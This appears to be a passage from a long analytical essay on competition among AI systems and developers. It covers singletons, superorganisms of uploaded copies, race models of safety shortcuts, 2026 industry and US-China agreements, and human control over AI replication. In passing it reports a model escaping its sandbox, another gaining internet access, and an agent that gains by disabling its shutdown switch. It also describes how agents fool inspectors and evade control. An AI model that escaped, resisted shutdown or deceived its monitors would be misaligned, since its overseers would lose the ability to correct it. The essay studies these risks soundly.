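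Competition may have changed human life against people's wishes before, and Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives agriculture as an example. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. They spread even though early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future could still be good.

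Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as signals, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow it. One reason for doubt is that software that copies itself does not need to attract a mate. Another is that an auditor could check the software's abilities with less effort than the software would need to display them, just as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. An extravagant display may also have no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth in public.

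The agents that lose this competition might survive and keep everything they own while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because their rivals would claim the resources of space and use them only for further growth.

### Changing what competition rewards

One of the two ways Bostrom sees to protect agents that spend resources on things people value is to prevent more competitive variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could almost eliminate copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or combine modules. To prevent all such changes, a society might have to ban experiments and stay as it is forever. Besides, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, so competitive variants already exist.

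The other way is to change the *fitness function*, which determines how fast each type spreads. Suppose agents that outsource all their thinking earn 110 for every 100 that other agents earn, and both types spend their income on making copies. A 10% tax on the outsourcers leaves them with 99, so they no longer spread faster, and a government can give the revenue to the others. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He doesn't object to unconscious machines that make everyone richer without crowding out conscious beings.

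People who value art and play could pay for them without any help from a government. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, for three reasons:

- The more productive agents might steal from the others, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them.
- The others might change their values over time, or have descendants with different values.
- A million people may all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference. Each therefore spends the money on something else.

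A single country could impose the tax, but it would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and the one with the tax grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%. After about 71 years, the country without the tax is twice as large. If these are weekly growth rates, as they might be in an economy of uploads, this takes less than a year and a half. A government that foresees this may drop the tax immediately. The tax stops selection among the country's own agents, but selection among countries then works against the tax. A singleton has no rivals, so it can grow more slowly without being overtaken.

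Agents whose values make them less efficient might also survive a war against more efficient ones. Both sides would form alliances, and some of the less efficient agents might join the winning one. They would be safe if its members could bind themselves to it permanently. But Bostrom points out that such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that people could create one without first fighting a war.

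Bostrom concludes that a singleton is necessary only if uncontrolled competition would lead to one of these bad outcomes, and he says there is no strong reason to assume either that it would or that it wouldn't. His argument also assumes that fast-growing rivals can eventually overwhelm slower ones.

Assadi drops that last assumption and lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The strongest forms of coordination would count as singletons under Bostrom's definition, but a defensive advantage would not. The Andaman islanders, for instance, could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi combines the three possibilities in a lower bound:

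P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the estimates for these probabilities are 50%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 15%. If all three are equal, each must be about 21% or less to bring the bound below 1%. The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three safeguards are missing. Someone who thinks competition might turn out well anyway would get a lower figure.

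### Copies that act as one

A singleton needs police and officials who remain loyal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copying uploads could supply them. He uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. In a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

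An operator could save an upload when it is rested and working at its best, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism accepts deletion because other copies will pursue the same aims. The group could also train thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best performers.

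These advantages would help superorganisms outbid other uploads for computing power, and countries that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind. Selection could therefore remove the drive to survive from individual copies while making the group better at surviving. The group might also be more dangerous than its rivals. Shulman imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy and retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be terrible for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

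Starting each day's workers from the same saved file also keeps their values stable. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its values during each day of work. If each day's workers are copies of the previous day's, about 63% of the workforce will have changed values after 1,000 days. If the operator starts every day's workers from the saved file instead, only about one in a thousand will have changed by the end of any day, and the operator deletes those copies with the rest.

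Selection needs variation, so preserving goals faithfully across copies can stop selection among them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

But selection can still act between lineages. If two lineages have different goals and one spreads faster, perfect copying helps the faster one take over, because its advantage never fades. Preserving goals therefore ends selection only if every competing lineage has the same goals, or if an authority controls how fast each one spreads. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could build such an authority by staffing joint inspection teams with copies from each side. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state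 would keep them from bringing secrets home.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he points out that values are usually more unified within one brain than within a family, and more unified within a firm than within a nation. Keeping values the same across a very large group may therefore be expensive. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different tasks may develop different values. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values. For example, before copying itself, an upload could agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computing power.

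Resetting partly answers Hanson's point about separating values, because it restores the whole mind, so nobody has to find the values inside it. But it also erases what the copy has learned. Hanson expects superorganisms that rely on brief copies of a single upload to innovate much less, because it may be impossible to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. This is a serious disadvantage for a business but a smaller one for a police force that only enforces rules that rarely change. Shulman's method is therefore more convincing as a way to keep a singleton stable than as a reason to expect one superorganism to outcompete everyone else.

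### If the authority has a bad goal

A singleton might stop selection, but it does not stop an agent from reasoning that survival and resources would help it reach its goal. The problem gets worse if the agent is the singleton. Laws like those Omohundro proposed could not deter it, because nobody could enforce them against the highest authority. Tarsney's results also support the reasoning route most strongly for agents that can dominate everyone else, as a singleton could.

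Rivals may also be the only ones able to correct a single highest authority. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that a single AI whose alignment is subtly wrong has no backup and no independent check on its behaviour.

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of building an AI with a bad goal. If only one AI takes charge of the world, there is a 10% chance that its goal is bad. If ten developers each build one and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one AI has a bad goal, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them do. Ten AI systems are therefore safer only if the good ones can restrain the bad ones. If the developers use similar methods, they may all make the same mistake, so the ten systems would be less safe than this calculation suggests.

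An AI could also enforce a constitution that people have written. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might first align an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and then give it the power to do so. The first step is an agent-level fix. If it fails, people would be giving power to an AI that may use it for something else. An AI that interprets one clause slightly wrongly could enforce that error for as long as the AI lasts.

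A world government run by people would depend less on any one AI, but it would probably still use AI systems for inspection and defence, and each of those systems could reason about its own survival. The government could at least take its time testing them, because it would have no rival to fear. In Critch's scenario, by contrast, company boards stop correcting their AI chief executives because they are afraid of falling behind. A world government would therefore make it easier to develop fixes for the agents themselves, but would not remove the need for those fixes.

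The way people create a singleton matters too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who hoped that the United States would build superintelligence first and use its lead to establish a safety regime. The proposal assumes that China would not start a preventive war and that the American government would care about safety once it had the lead. A monopoly on superintelligence might also let someone inside the United States become a dictator.

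### Competition inside a singleton

Ending competition among the highest powers does not end it at lower levels. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson argues that selection would continue under a world government that decided who could reproduce. Under a democratic government, selection would favour whoever gained the most influence over the rules, and under a dictatorship, whoever best pleased the dictator. Wanting descendants would still be an advantage, but people would pursue them through politics.

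The same could happen among the departments of a government or the subsystems of an AI. Suppose two departments start with equal budgets. One spends everything on its work, delivers 100 units of results and reports 100. The other spends a tenth of its budget on making its reports look better, delivers 90 units and reports 105. If the authority sets each year's budgets in proportion to reported results, and each department keeps dividing its money the same way, the second department's budget will be twice the first's after about 14 years. This would happen even if neither department planned to take over or wanted to grow.

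Bostrom expects that a singleton would have to control its own evolution. Its laws would have to prevent any internal group from overturning its constitution, perhaps by taxing some kinds of agents more heavily and banning the most dangerous kinds. If it sent colonists into space, it could give them a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. This again requires reliable control over what agents want. A singleton can tolerate more variety if it can see what its departments do, but departments that can fool their inspectors have an advantage.

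### Decay, tyranny and doubts about trying

Hanson agrees that evolution will probably produce descendants who care mainly about having more descendants. The only way he sees to prevent this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole of civilisation. He does not think the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because such a civilisation might slowly decay.

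*Will World Government Rot?* (2021) compares systems that keep improving with systems that decline. Ecosystems and competitive industries tend to accumulate improvements, whereas individual organisms and large software systems become harder to maintain. Each change to an old program creates more connections between its parts, so further changes take more work, until writing a new program is easier. A world government might decline in the same way, with no outside rival to replace it.

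The evidence for this comparison is mixed. Hanson notes that older firms tend to grow more slowly, but also that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. He later added a survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) to support his view. He leaves open whether a very simple, modular world government could avoid decay. Bostrom's minimal singleton might be such a government, especially if it kept many different societies within it and let them learn from each other.

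A singleton that did not decay could be worse. Another of Hanson's essays, *Beware Competent World Govt*, describes a capable world government that aims to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might block every rival while the population gradually shrank towards extinction. An incompetent government would probably collapse eventually, giving people a chance to try something else.

The danger of permanent tyranny is similar. Bostrom acknowledges that people in a bad state today may leave or copy better ideas from abroad, and that other states may overtake it or intervene. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also objects that people under a world government could not move to a better-governed country. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global dictatorship could become more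 stable by stagnating, because it would have no competitors to keep up with.

The tools that would keep a singleton's values stable would help a dictator just as much. Shulman says that a government could have a loyal copy watch each resident, and could use those copies either to protect a liberal constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton keep a variety of societies inside it. This would make mistakes easier to notice, but a bad singleton could abolish those societies.

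Assadi discusses these dangers as *value erosion*, Allan Dafoe's term for the permanent loss of much of humanity's potential through competition. Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, but he is not sure that people could prevent one. If competition has shaped history more than decisions have, deciding to stop it may not achieve much. This worry is reasonable but not conclusive. As Assadi points out, people in the past lacked the technology to govern the whole world, so their failure to control competition is weaker evidence of what people could do in future.

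Assadi measures how tractable the problem is by how much the best realistic effort would reduce the probability of value erosion. If an effort reduces it from 15% to 14%, its benefit is one percentage point. If the same effort raises the probability of permanent tyranny by two points, and the two outcomes are equally bad, people should not make the effort. The outcomes may not be equally bad, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad life in an evolutionary future would be. He suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be better than promoting a world government.

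## Agreements to slow a race

Developers could also agree to slow down without putting anyone in charge of all of them, which would be one form of the coordination among many powers that Assadi suggests. Several developers would stay in business, but each would promise, for instance, to finish certain safety work before training a stronger model. The case for such a promise rests on the idea that developers are in a race and skip precautions because they fear finishing second.

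### Why racing teams skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

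A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 if the team does not care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is small, the teams have nearly equal capabilities, so taking risks matters more than skill.

If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

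With two teams and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½, so there is an even chance of disaster. Each team's expected utility is ½ × ½ = 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected utility would be 0.5. An agreement to take full precautions could therefore double each team's expected utility.

Each team also has a reason to break the agreement. If one secretly lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time and its expected utility rises to about 0.54.

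### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. With capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1.

If every team knows every capability, the leader watches the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would need a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake.

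Take two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and keep *µ* and *e* at 1. The stronger team wins in all three cases, but it takes different precautions:

- If neither team knows any capability, its safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.
- If each knows only its own, its safety level is 0.8/2 = 0.4 and the chance is 60%.
- If both know everything, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance is 70%.

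Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

- No information: 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.
- Private information: 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* is less than *K*, and otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).
- Public information: 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *e*. Otherwise, add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) to that figure.

| Teams | *e* | *µ* | No information | Private | Public |
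|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger role for skill. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (*µ*) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

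Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging teams, and making agreements that move teams away from the safety levels they would choose alone. Their result about information complicates such agreements, because inspectors who check on a developer may also learn how far ahead it is. If they pass this on and the agreement collapses, the race may be more dangerous than before. Inspectors could instead report only whether each developer has kept the rules.

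### Developers who copy each other

Real companies may not calculate their best response to every rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, so careless practices can spread when careless developers succeed.

In the model, two developers race through a series of rounds, earning a small benefit in each. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they split it if they finish together. A careful developer pays for precautions and works at a speed of 1. A careless one pays nothing and works at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

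If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for this case:

- Developers are better off if all of them are careful when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.
- Imitation favours careful developers only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. To see why they differ, suppose *p* is 60% and the prize is worth 1 to a careful winner, but 1.5 to a careless one because it arrives in two-thirds of the time.

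- Two careful developers get 0.5 each.
- Two careless ones get 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 each.
- If a careless developer meets a careful one, the careless one gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the careful one gets nothing.

In an evenly mixed population, careless developers get an average payoff of 0.45 and careful ones 0.25. Others copy the careless ones until everybody is careless and gets 0.3, instead of the 0.5 they would get if everybody were careful. Regulation helps in this case. When the risk *p* is above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. When it is below 33%, Han and colleagues find that regulation does harm, because the extra speed is worth the risk. At 20%, for example, two careless developers get 0.6 each, more than two careful ones.

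When more teams compete, regulation is needed over a wider range of risks, because one careless team can beat all the others to the prize.

In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize, and careful developers usually prevail. When the risk is fairly low, they may be more careful than is good for them. In that case, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking, partly by monitoring developers less.

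This advice depends on who bears the losses from a setback. Welfare in the model is the average benefit to the developers. The thresholds for a short race stay the same if the racers share the losses among themselves, but a disaster caused by powerful AI could harm many people outside the race. If outsiders also lose 10 units in each setback and *v* is still 1.5, careless development is worse overall once *p* is above about 2%. Developers who ignore the outsiders' losses still become careful only when *p* is above 78%, so regulation would help for most values of *p*.

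### Two kinds of selection

Han and colleagues describe selection among developers, in which companies copy the practices of successful rivals and companies with successful practices grow. Selection among AI systems is a separate process. Even a careful developer can keep whichever of its agents is hardest to replace, as in Hendrycks's example of the entangled AI.

An agreement to slow a race mainly changes selection among developers. If everyone complies, a company no longer gains by skipping precautions. The effect on selection among AI systems depends on what counts as a generation. In the earlier example with a 5% handicap, an agreement that doubles the time between yearly releases lets the helpful systems keep their majority for 180 years instead of 90. But if the generations are daily rounds of copying among agents already in use, a pause in training new models does not slow selection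 among them.

To affect this second kind of selection, an agreement would also have to cover which existing systems companies may copy and adapt.

### Pausing alone

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, pledged in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 and, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, dropped the pledge. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant pausing while rivals carried on.

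Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage of the new policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The one that paused would also become less able to do safety research. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

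A lone pause can make the world safer or less safe, depending on who pauses. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with no information and *µ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% when one of three identical teams drops out. Anthropic's argument holds only if the team that drops out is more careful than the rest. Suppose three developers are equally likely to win, and their chances of causing a disaster are 10%, 60% and 60%, so the overall risk is about 43%. If the careful one leaves and the others carry on as before, the risk rises to 60%.

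The others might not carry on as before if one developer pauses. If having one less rival leads them to cut their own risk from 60% to 40%, the pause makes everyone slightly safer. Another reason to distrust the argument against pausing is that any developer can use it to keep going if it believes it is more careful than its rivals, and they cannot all be right about that.

A developer could avoid falling far behind by promising to slow down only while its rivals do. Han and colleagues model such a strategy, in which a conditional developer starts out careful and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. This does not help in a short race, because a careless opponent already has a lead by the time the conditional developer reacts, and goes on to win the prize. The promise works only if developers can detect cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

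OpenAI paused frontier training on its own twice in 2026. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment). The company also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second came in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

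These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were short, and OpenAI had its own reasons for them, since an escaped model can damage the company that built it. In terms of Han's model, *p* was high enough that being careful benefited the company even without an agreement. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months to prevent harm mostly to other people.

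### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess both, and appoint an independent committee of its board to make sure problems get fixed.

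The accord has no legal force. According to Mondaq, it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision and does not specify what an auditor must test. At a later meeting with administration officials, the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as The Standard reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

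None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train new models. The accord could slow the race indirectly if auditors found faults that took time to fix, but the companies choose their own auditors, and no outside body can order them to stop. Developers that did not sign have promised nothing, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry. It also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. That investigation may constrain them more than the accord does because it relies on existing law.

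Developers outside an agreement matter more the longer it lasts. Suppose four of five equally large developers agree to hold their growth to 50% a year while the fifth doubles in size every year. The fifth will be as large as the other four combined after about five years.

The most important parties outside an American agreement are in China. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed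 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After that meeting Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. The article adds that the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.

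In the race model, chip restrictions may widen the leader's advantage (*Δ*), which lets it take more precautions, but they may also increase enmity (*e*), which has the opposite effect. If *Δ* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, a leader that knows both values can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If restrictions raise *Δ* to 0.4 but also raise *e* to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5.

### Checking a slowdown

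An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, but the one planned by the United States and China is still unfinished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

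A warning after an accident also gives inspectors little evidence of whether a developer has slowed down. They would need to know what the developer is training while the training is under way, including any undeclared work.

OpenAI's September pause shows how much currently depends on a company's own word. OpenAI decided when to stop, tested its repairs with its own teams of AI agents, and decided when to resume. In a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

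The penalty for getting caught also has to be large enough to deter carelessness. In Han's model, a careless developer that gets caught loses its benefit for that round. In a short race, this loss is small compared with the final prize, and the result is the same even if the developer also loses the benefits of every later round. Audits alone may therefore do little to slow a race that developers expect to end soon.

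Suppose instead that inspectors can take away everything, including the prize. In the example with *v* at 1.5 and *p* at 60%, careless developers averaged 0.45 in a mixed population and careful ones 0.25. If inspectors catch a careless developer with probability *d*, its average falls to 0.45 × (1 − *d*), even before counting what its rivals gain. Carefulness then spreads if *d* is above about 44%. Inspectors can miss some cheats, but someone must have the power to keep a cheat's AI off the market. Neither the accord nor the published terms of the US-China dialogue give anyone that power.

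### A careful developer without rivals

An agreement to slow a race does not change a finished agent's incentives, even if everybody keeps it. If the developer in the switch example takes two extra years but gives the agent the same goal, the agent still does better by disabling its switch.

The race models leave out the possibility that nobody yet knows how to make the AI safe. They assume that a developer can make its AI safe by giving up enough speed, so in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a single team with no rivals takes full precautions and never causes a disaster. Suppose instead that the best precautions available work only 70% of the time. Two teams racing with safety levels of ½ then have a 65% chance of disaster. An agreement that makes both take full precautions reduces it to 30%, and removing all rivals would not reduce it further.

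Reducing the remaining 30% risk depends on research into the agents themselves, and an agreement provides time for it. If each year of research reduces the risk by a fifth, a three-year delay lowers it to about 15%. If the developers spend those years on something else, the risk stays at 30%.

The type of safety work matters too. OpenAI used its September pause mostly to repair software, restrict network access and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems. In the switch example, such measures increase what the agent loses by resisting or reduce its chance of success. But shutdown would still harm the agent's goal, so a more capable agent may again find resistance worthwhile.

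## Human control over AI replication

An agreement to slow training leaves companies and users free to copy the systems they already have. People could instead control copying, so that no AI system multiplies or alters itself without human approval. If people decide how many copies of each system are made, they also decide which traits spread.

Researchers disagree about how complete this control has to be. Some want total central control over AI reproduction. Others agree that AI systems reproducing on their own would be dangerous, but think developers already control reproduction and have good reasons to keep doing so.

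### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue for total human control over AI replication. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder* setting, people choose the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* setting, systems reproduce in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria, so the systems best at getting copied spread.

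The evidence about ecosystems includes decades of experiments with digital organisms. In one, Tierra, small programs copy themselves inside a closed environment and compete for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own, and others then evolved to exploit the parasites. None of the programs could reason, so Tierra is good evidence that selection alone can produce selfish behaviour. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start and nobody was choosing among them.

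*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, summarises the paper. It points out that an organism can do harm without being clever, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms, because they can pass on what they have learned and improve their own design instead of relying on chance mutations. The paper's main recommendation is that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

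Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. The philosopher Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests, which are programming problems. He is right that people set the criteria, but a machine now supplies the variations, and a breeder who selects only for coding ability may not notice what else has changed.

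### Dogs, cats and airlines

Boudry had already set out his position with the philosopher Simon Friederich, in reply to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They deny that this tells anyone which traits will spread. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with several dimensions:

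- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents
- whether small changes have small effects on fitness
- how much success depends on an individual's own features and how much on luck
- whether traits pass only from parent to offspring, or also between unrelated individuals
- how far intelligent agents direct the variation and the selection.

AI development differs greatly from typical evolution in nature. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, replace whole designs at once, and make changes because they expect them to work. Boudry and Friederich think borrowing mixes the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". This is doubtful as a general rule, because bacteria borrow genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics sooner. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might likewise work out which abilities it needs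 to survive and find code that provides them.

Boudry and Friederich care most about how much intelligent agents direct the selection. They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Dogs are a better model for AI, because breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding. Selection then favours meekness, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold.

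Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But Boudry and Friederich claim that the breeder's wishes determine the result, so nobody can infer that AI systems will be selfish just because they undergo selection.

They extend this to markets. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

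Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from these industries in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators may not be able to list the ways it can fail, and its developers do not understand its inner workings. They reply that its many uses also provide many ways to test it, and that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing genetics, though they occasionally produced bad results, such as a poisonous new variety of potato.

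The examples of airlines and nuclear power are reassuring about faults that buyers can see and dislike. They are less reassuring about Hendrycks's entangled AI, which people keep because removing it is a nuisance, and which can spread without anyone wanting it. Darwin called the equivalent process in farming *unconscious selection*, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without intending to change it. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection but say little about what it might favour in AI. If companies unconsciously select for systems that are hard to remove, that trait can spread even though humans control which systems are reproduced.

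### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues object that domestication worked because breeders selected for traits such as milk yield and coat colour, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system escape control. Boudry answers that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program's aims and abilities are limited to chess. An agent that manages a company's computers becomes more useful by learning about the machines and permissions that people use to control it.

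They also object that there is no single breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may select for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that AI systems will all end up selfish in the same way. If a company makes an AI system addictive on purpose, he blames the company, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

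This answer preserves the distinction between the two kinds of selection, but it also supports much of the case for Müller and colleagues' remedy. If some breeders have bad aims, leaving every breeder free to choose is not enough, whether or not the process counts as Darwinian. Boudry's example of farmers is a better argument against the prediction that all AI systems will become selfish than against central control.

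In July 2026 PNAS published a commentary in which Boudry condensed these arguments. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published alongside it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

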